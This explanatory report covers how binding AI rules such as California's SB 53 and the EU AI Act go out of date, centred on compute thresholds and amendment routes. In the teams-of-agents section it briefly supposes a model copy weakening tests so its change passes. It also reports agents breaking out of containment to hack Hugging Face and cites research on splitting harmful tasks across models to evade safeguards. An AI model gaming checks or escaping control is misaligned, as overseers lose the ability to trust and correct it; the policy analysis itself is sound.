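# Revising binding AI rules after new capabilities and accidents

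## What is a binding AI rule, and which parts of it go out of date?

A binding AI rule is a duty concerning the development or use of artificial intelligence that a regulator, public prosecutor or court can enforce. Most recent binding rules deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models in 2025, and Illinois became the third American state to do so in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, an overview by the startup advocacy group Engine. Legislators write such rules for the systems that exist at the time, but developers replace those systems within months, so a rule can become outdated long before anyone repeals it. How hard it is to update a rule depends on what kind of rule it is and which part is out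 of date.

### Who can change what

The most familiar kind of rule is the statute, a law that a legislature passes. Courts can read a statute narrowly or strike it down, but only the legislature can rewrite it. Statutes are usually the slowest rules to update, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how specific frontier AI rules should be.

A regulation is binding detail that an executive agency issues under a power the statute gives it. The agency can amend its own regulation, within limits. American agencies normally have to publish a draft, take comments from the public and then wait 30 days after publishing the final text, as Winter and Bullock explain in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. They can sometimes skip steps: in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips with a rule that took effect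 less than a week after its announcement. In the EU, the Commission can adopt delegated acts, which change non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. (The vocabulary is a trap here. The EU calls the AI Act a "Regulation", but Parliament and the Council passed it, so in the sense used here it is a statute.)

Many technical standards are voluntary, but a standard gains legal force when a law attaches a consequence to it. A company that follows a standard from one of the EU's appointed standards bodies gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities presume it has complied with the law behind the standard. Official codes of practice can work in a similar way. Whoever edits such a document in practice changes what the law requires. For standards, the editor is typically a committee of companies and other interested parties, often working by consensus.

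Treaties bind states, and the states that joined ordinarily have to agree to any amendment. A treaty usually affects companies only through the national laws that implement it.

The newest form of binding rule begins as a company's own promise. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are documents describing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to writing one. Some laws now require large developers to have such a framework and follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, describes an emerging consensus on this approach, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the measures in California, New York and Illinois. Unusually, the developer can rewrite its own binding commitment, subject to any conditions the statute places on revisions.

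### One law, taken apart

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a good example because it is short and contains every part worth examining. It followed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Its scope depends on two numbers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. If all eight billion people on Earth did one such operation every second, reaching 10^26 would take them about 400 million years. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is a developer of frontier models with more than $500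 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Then come the definitions, of which "catastrophic risk" does the most work. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition contains a closed list of dangers:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
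- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model). The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if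 there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The legislators apparently expected the act's scope to go out of date first. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise them every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only advise, so the 10^26 threshold stays until the legislature changes it. The legislators also acknowledged in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

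That yearly exercise does not cover the list of dangers, which could become just as outdated. If a model threatened mass harm in a fourth way, that would not be a "catastrophic risk" under the statute, however many people it could hurt. The deadlines are less likely to go out of date, though a yearly review of the framework looks too infrequent when a developer releases several models in a year.

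Provisions that refer to harm or honesty, without mentioning the technology, go out of date slowly. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban would make as much sense for a system built on entirely new principles. A developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident also faces a civil penalty whatever kind of model was involved. The act must be construed liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which gives courts some room when the wording goes out of date.

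Even these parts depend on things that change. The penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer large enough to be required to have a framework, and that share shrinks as revenues grow. The duty to report is durable, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds listed in the statute require harm to have already happened.

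### Stand-ins for danger

The EU AI Act sets a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26. Schuett and colleagues write that training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. They describe compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Each of those models is then assessed to decide which further requirements apply.

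Regulating dangerous models directly is difficult because a developer needs to know whether a rule covers a model before training it, and capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions under SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are in effect the criteria for a good stand-in for danger. Legislators use training compute roughly because it meets all three fairly well, while danger itself does badly on all of them.

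A legal rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy term or metric that fails to serve the rule's purpose. Winter and Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, call this the governance misspecification problem. They borrow the term from AI research, where "misspecification" describes a system that pursues the measurable goal its designers gave it instead of the one they meant. They start with a rule made famous by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, "no vehicles in the park". If the purpose was to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive because it also bans vehicles that emit none. It is underinclusive if the purpose was to stop loud music, since most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. Some mismatch is tolerable. A 55 mph speed limit prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely".

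Some rules go badly out of date because their drafters wrongly predicted which technology people would use. In 1992 the US Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape recorders, expecting them in every home, and defined digital recordings to exclude anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The MP3 player, which copied its music from hard drives, made the law obsolete less than six years after it passed. A federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the device.

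A number that is sensible when a rule is drafted can go out of date as technology improves. In 1991 American export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the 1991 figure. Meanwhile, buyers had learned to link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold on this metric would have worked. The metric stayed in force until 2006.

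Sometimes the regulated party deliberately designs around the limit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which did not count as being in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording in 1979. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the measures used in AI oversight degrade in a related way once developers optimise for them, and that replacing each failed test with a better one treats a general problem as a series of separate ones.

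Winter and Bullock chose these cases as illustrations and do not compare how often rules on settled technologies fail, so the cases show that misspecification happens and can be expensive, but give little evidence of how often it happens. Winter and Bullock's argument about compute does not depend on that frequency. Computing power gets cheaper, so more models cross a fixed line. Training methods also get more efficient, so models below the line become more capable. Training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy cost about $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed threshold therefore tends to become both overinclusive and underinclusive.

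Another difficulty with counting operations in training is that much of a system's capability now comes from what happens after training.

- A reasoning model is one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so that it gains ability from computation at the time of use. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example: given a hard mathematics problem, it could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again before replying.
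- Scaffolding is software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. A coding assistant is a typical case, in which the software lets the model edit files, run the program, read the error messages and try again.
- A multi-agent system joins several copies of a model, or several different models, into a team. One copy might divide a research question into parts, others look into the parts separately, and another checks the results.

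SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so the training of a reasoning model is included. It does not count the computation a model uses while answering, and adding scaffolding or having models work together does not increase the total.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Worry about law falling behind technology is much older than frontier AI. Marchant (2011) gave the standard account of this "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. Marchant argues that technologies are developing ever faster while legislation, regulation and litigation are, if anything, slowing down, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. In the introduction to the book that contains this chapter (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew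 Askland uses privacy law as an example of how regulations often address a version of a technology that is already out of date.

The other classic statement comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this is partly because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have by then grown up around it.

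Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a legislature that could amend its laws overnight would solve only the pacing problem. It would still face the first half of the dilemma, since it would not yet know what to write. Besides watching for errors, Collingridge advised making decisions that people can correct later, keeping a range of technical options open, and depending less on any single one. Genus and Stirling think the many people who cite him neglect this advice.

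Scholars disagree about whether faster technology calls for faster law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this inference is intuitive and widely held but often wrong. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position and recommends rules with built-in learning and updating as the default for emerging technologies.

### Principles or specific rules

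Regulators can reduce the need for revisions by writing less detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues applied the old debate between specific rules and principles to frontier AI. A specific rule requires or prohibits a particular behaviour, such as driving no faster than 70 miles per hour or testing every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed or making frontier systems safe and secure, and leaves the method to the people it binds. Specific rules give companies more certainty about what the law requires and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and can work before anyone knows the right method, but they shift part of the responsibility to the companies.

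Schuett and colleagues place principles and specific rules on a spectrum. They recommend starting frontier AI regulation near the principles end, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and probably making it more specific as knowledge grows. They say this approach assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that the expertise sits mostly inside the companies, and that companies' incentives differ from the public interest. The last assumption is why they emphasize oversight. Regulation can also become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, once it was clear that the detailed rules had been burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

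SB 53 is close to this approach. It names the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer set the capability thresholds and safeguards. The details the developer writes then become enforceable. Illinois added some of the missing oversight by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies (Fortune, 2026). That duty begins in 2028.

Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, doubts that broad wording is enough to keep a rule up to date. The first draft of the EU AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended purpose, in terms meant to be general enough to survive technical change. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, and the model behind it could help with a diagnosis, a poem or a computer program, so it did not fit categories based on purpose, even when they were read generously. Lawmakers added a separate chapter for general-purpose models,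 which they could do fairly easily only because the act had not yet passed. This is a strong example against broad categories, but a weaker one against a principle like "frontier systems should be safe and secure", which does not depend on sorting systems by purpose. A principle that general, however, leaves nearly everything to whoever interprets it.

All of these choices affect both a rule's stability (how far those bound by it can rely on it staying the same) and its responsiveness (how quickly it changes once the facts behind it have changed). Making a rule more stable usually makes it less responsive. A developer planning a long and costly training run wants stability, while a public facing a newly discovered danger wants responsiveness.

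## How did new capabilities outrun rules already written?

Laws on frontier models mostly identify those models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Both numbers date from 2023. Since then, developers have found ways to make systems more capable while adding little or nothing to the count, and they have learned to get more out of each operation.

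### How a compute threshold works

A developer can work out roughly where a model will fall before training it. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the adjustment takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of text, the main training run, called pretraining, therefore takes about

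C = 6 × N × D

operations. At the start of 2025 leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. A model with 400 billion parameters would then need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of California's.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model capable enough.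 California has no equivalent of either step, so whether its law covers a general-purpose model depends only on training compute.

Both laws count computation beyond pretraining. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of examples), reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success) and "other material modifications". The EU act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. One of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) extends this to computation used for anything meant to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model).

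Companies that modify someone else's model need a separate rule. Under SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Commission's 2025 guidelines instead set a proportional threshold, under which a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

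### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. The EU's was low enough to include GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023. The Biden administration had introduced the higher number in an executive order that October as a threshold for the next generation, since no model on the market had reached it. The first model to cross it, by Maldonado's account, was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025.

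State legislators then adopted the American threshold. SB 1047 combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. New York's law originally had a cost test too, and covered distilled models, which developers train cheaply on the outputs of a stronger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same threshold.

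Maldonado writes that these definitions have no strong technical basis. That is fair, but supporters of SB 53 also make a practical argument in a California Legislature analysis, pointing out that the bill reaches only companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training.

There was also a technical reason to expect the number to work for a while. Researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as computation and data increase. Caputo explains that this suited regulators because they could roughly forecast a model's capabilities from what went into it, and could find the companies that mattered by tracking scarce chips and energy.

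### Computation at the time of use

Reasoning models weakened the link between training and ability. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model above uses roughly 8 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand-token answer. If a user instead has it work on a hard problem for ten million tokens, trying many approaches and comparing the results, it may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. This takes about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of what went into training.

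Legislators therefore can't fix the threshold by adding the computation spent on use to the total, because even a very long attempt at a dangerous task would barely increase it. They would need a separate measure, such as computation per task, but a developer can't know that in advance because it depends on the customer.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that governance through training thresholds breaks down if developers mostly scale up inference (running a trained model) after release. If they mostly use inference inside the laboratory to produce better training material for the next model, he argued, the effects are harder to predict. The law also treats the two cases differently. Reinforcement learning counts toward the training threshold in California, and synthetic data counts in the EU, but a customer's long reasoning session counts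 in neither. Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch the EU's phrase about cumulative training computation "quite far" to capture what makes reasoning models capable.

The timing fits this account. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Because these two developments arrived together, we can't tell from the timing how much of the gain came from training that the law does count.

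Caputo also gave weight to reports that pretraining itself was stalling, partly for lack of text. Those reports now look wrong. In December 2026, Larsen, Lifland and Westover wrote in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI's pretraining results showed "remarkable acceleration" over the previous year or so. The thresholds had problems even though pretraining kept improving, because the improvement required smaller training runs than outsiders had assumed.

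### The same ability for less training

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, as a LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If the figure had covered pretraining alone, the rest of the training might still have taken the models over California's legal threshold.

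More efficient training is a large part of the explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, researchers arrive at such a figure by placing many models on a common scale of capability, adding data on the computation used to train each one, and estimating how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software.

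At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years.

| Time from now | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| About 15 months | 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The estimate is an average, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the tenfold drop would take about 25 months instead of 15. Even 25 months is a short time when only a legislature can change the number. If the sixfold rate has held since the Biden order of October 2023, an ability that needed 10^26 operations at that time now needs about 4 × 10^23.

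California's requirements for a model below the compute threshold depend on which duties apply to individual models and which apply to the developer. Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another, equally capable, with 8 × 10^25. The first model makes the company a large frontier developer. The second is below the threshold, so only the duties that apply to the developer cover it.

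| Duty under SB 53 | Who has the duty | Does it reach the second model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No. The company needs a framework, but can leave this model out of it |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No. The incident has to involve a frontier model |
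| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Partly. The ban covers claims about how the company manages such risk |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Partly. Employees keep their protection, but the danger they report generally has to come from a frontier model |

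A company can voluntarily apply its framework to the second model. The larger gap is that the duties don't apply to companies that never cross the threshold. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a frontier developer as one that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company whose largest training run uses 9 × 10^25 operations therefore has none of these duties, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models are.

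Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that lawmakers meant the number only as a first filter. It is easy to apply before training, and a university or small company that cannot afford a run that large knows it is exempt. Covering a developer unnecessarily also does fairly little harm, because SB 53 mainly requires it to write and publish documents. These are good reasons to have some compute threshold but much weaker reasons to set it at 10^26, because a filter is little use if it misses some of the most capable models.

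Training compute is also harder for outsiders to verify than supporters of compute thresholds hoped. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish's statement that laboratories usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons and that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator with the power to demand records could still check the figures.

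### Teams of agents

Nearly all of these duties apply to a single model, but people increasingly use models in combination. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt split harmful tasks into parts. A capable model with good safeguards handled the difficult but innocent parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards handled the easy but malicious ones. On tasks such as writing hacking scripts, the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone, so testing the two models separately would have underestimated the danger.

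Teams can also fail when most of their members work as intended. For example, three copies of a model might maintain a company's software. The first writes a change, the second approves it because it passes the tests, and the third installs it. If the first copy weakened the tests to get its change through, the other two can follow their instructions exactly and still approve and install broken software.

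SB 53 treats a thousand copies of a model as one model with one training total. A start-up that builds a powerful team from copies of another company's model has trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer under the law. The EU act has separate rules for AI systems, but they depend on what people use the system for, such as running critical infrastructure or deciding who gets into a school. Its systemic-risk duties apply to "models". Caputo calls this choice of word a liability now that systems and agents may be replacing models as significant sources of risk, though the drafters of the EU's code of practice were trying to close the gap.

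In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

It still makes sense to place duties on the model's developer, which usually knows most about the model and controls its safeguards. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, warns that this could change if models start learning permanently from everyday use. As of December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could do this. If one did, a university's copy might gradually acquire abilities that the developer never tested for, and the original training count would no longer describe the model in use.

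### Models caught after the frontier has moved on

A fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

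The same may happen to the American threshold. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and argues that covering so many would burden harmless developers and dilute a regime meant for a handful of systems. The projections may be too high, because they depend partly on outside estimates of secret training runs, and the estimates for Claude were too high.

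How much this matters depends on whether "dangerous" is relative or absolute. If lawmakers want to watch the most capable models of the day, a model like GPT-4 no longer belongs on the list, but if they are worried about a particular ability, the model's age is irrelevant. A model that can help a novice build a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030, even if it is far behind the frontier by then. Better defences might make it less dangerous, but the release of newer models would not.

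### Where else could lawmakers draw the line?

The simplest fix is to change the threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Some in Europe complain that 10^25 covers too many models. In the United States, Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10^25. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The proposal would cover many of the models that California now misses, without lowering the threshold for small developers. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

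A relative threshold compares each model with the best ones available. The EU act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A relative definition keeps up with the frontier without amendment. But a developer may not know whether it applies, since that depends on what competitors release, and a model with a dangerous ability is no longer covered once enough better models appear. Comparing models by training compute would not help much, because an unusually efficient developer could match the leaders with far less of it.

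Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on the abilities relevant to these risks and update it regularly. But a developer can run the decisive tests only once the model exists, and someone still has to decide which models to test. Caputo expects the EU's compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the authorities have limited staff and need a cutoff for making that decision.

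In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits on their own progress using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss is a single number that reflects efficiency gains a count of operations does not capture. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out part of what makes current models capable. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game it. They note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

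The remaining option is to regulate the company. A law could apply to every large AI developer and cover all its models, its internal use of them and any teams of agents it runs. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for this, since Anthropic would be covered however little computation it used. SB 53 partly does this with its $500 million revenue test, but the test only matters for companies that have crossed the 10^26 threshold. A revenue test might also miss a well-funded start-up that builds a frontier model before it sells anything, so a test based on research spending would work better there. Neither test would catch a small company that had found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

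## How can the EU AI Act be changed, and how fast?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can bring a single model under the AI Act's systemic-risk duties without anyone else's consent. To change a number or a list in the Act, it must give Parliament (the EU's elected chamber) and the Council (ministers from the 27 member governments) a chance to object. Almost everything else can change only if the Commission proposes an amendment and Parliament and the Council both pass it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the text as it stood on July 30, 2026, days after an amending law took effect.

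| Route | Who decides | What can change | Who can stop it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a model (Article 52) | Commission | Whether one model has systemic-risk duties | Nobody in advance | No minimum |
| Guidelines (Articles 6 and 96) | Commission | How the Commission interprets the Act | Nobody in advance | No minimum |
| Updating the code of practice (Article 56) | Experts and companies draft, the Commission assesses | An accepted way to comply | Any company can refuse to sign | About nine months for the first code |
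| Delegated act (Articles 7, 51, 52 and 97) | Commission | Compute threshold, systemic-risk criteria, high-risk uses | Parliament or Council | Usually three to six months after adoption |
| Periodic evaluation (Article 112) | Commission | Nothing directly | Nobody | Yearly for two lists, mostly every four years for the rest |
| Full amendment | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Anything in the Act | Parliament or Council | Eight months in 2025–26, over three years for the original Act |

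### Designating a single model

Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. Designation changes how the Act applies to that model without amending the text. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

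If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and it performs as well as the leading ones, the company should notify the Commission within two weeks, because the legal test is capability and the compute threshold only creates a presumption. If the company doesn't, the Commission can designate the model once it learns what the model can do. The company can challenge that decision in court, and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

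Designation is quick because it concerns one model, but this means the Commission needs evidence about each model, and it has few people to gather it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. If several companies each release a new model every few months, a unit of that size will struggle to keep up.

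### Guidelines and the code of practice

Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind the courts, but companies have good reason to follow them, since the Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model is set in guidelines, so the Commission could change that fraction without amending the Act.

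Guidelines can still be slow to produce. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, listed a dozen sets still in preparation. Legislators later cited late guidance as one reason for postponing some of the Act's duties.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to reassessing a model's risks after a serious incident. Providers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance to the Commission another way. The code carries less weight than a formal European standard because following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

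Article 56 makes the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, responsible for encouraging reviews of the code. Independent experts took about nine months to draft the first version, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. An update to one chapter could be faster. The 2026 amendment also removed an optional step in which the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that involves a committee of member states. The Commission now just publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. But no company has to sign a new version, so the AI Office probably can't make the code much stricter than the main developers will accept.

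### Delegated acts

For several parts of the Act that were likely to go out of date, legislators gave the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts. With these it can:

- change the compute threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators of capability (Article 51(3));
- update the criteria for designating models (Article 52(4));
- add, modify or remove uses on the list of high-risk AI systems in Annex III, such as filtering job applications (Article 7);
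- change the conditions under which a system on that list escapes the high-risk category (Article 6).

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restates the procedure for delegated acts. The Commission drafts the act, consults experts from the member states, adopts it and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either of them can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force, and it can do so sooner if both say in advance that they will not object. Neither can amend the act. The EU treaties make rejection difficult by requiring a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, though those already in force stay valid.

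A change usually takes effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it. Drafting takes additional time, and the Act sets no general limit on how long.

The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of eight existing areas, such as employment or education. It could add a new kind of hiring software, but adding a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers would take a full amendment because it fits none of the areas. The Commission may also have to wait until December 2, 2027 to add anything. *Article 7*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the provision, gives that as the date when the article starts to apply, because it belongs to the group of high-risk rules that legislators postponed in 2026. On that reading, legislators delayed both the duties that depend on the list and the power to correct it.

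### The case of the compute threshold

The threshold of 10^25 operations is a good test of these powers because legislators expected it to become outdated. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to update it. The wording is also mandatory, since the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. The figure was still 10^25 on July 30, and the law that amended dozens of the Act's provisions that month did not change Article 51.

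The veto period does not explain the delay. If the Commission had notified Parliament and the Council of a new threshold on April 9, the day of Bertuzzi's report, the three-month veto period would have ended on July 9, more than three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. An extension would have moved the end to October. Bertuzzi described the threshold as an early test of how adaptable regulation fits with legal predictability.

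The Commission also has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and the two reasons in Article 51(3) for changing it can conflict. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, if the threshold is meant to cover only the leading models, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

It would be difficult to force the Commission to update the compute threshold. The Commission has a duty to update it when "necessary", but it judges for itself when that is, and it has no deadline. A duty with a deadline is easier to enforce. In 2013 the Commission missed a legal deadline for adopting criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to meet its obligations.

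### Scheduled reviews

Article 112 sets dates only for reviews. Each year, the Commission must assess whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending, and report to Parliament and the Council. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it must evaluate whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether to change the transparency rules and the system of supervision. It must also assess by that date whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must report on the Act as a whole by August 2, 2029. If a review finds that the main text needs changing, the Commission still has to propose an amendment and get it passed.

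The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold at any time, but it has no early deadline for considering a change, because none of the reviews due before 2029 specifically covers the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must reconsider the state's threshold every year but cannot change it. The EU's 2029 report will come five years after the Act entered into force. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, it will fall by a factor of nearly 8,000 over that period.

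### Full amendment and the Digital Omnibus

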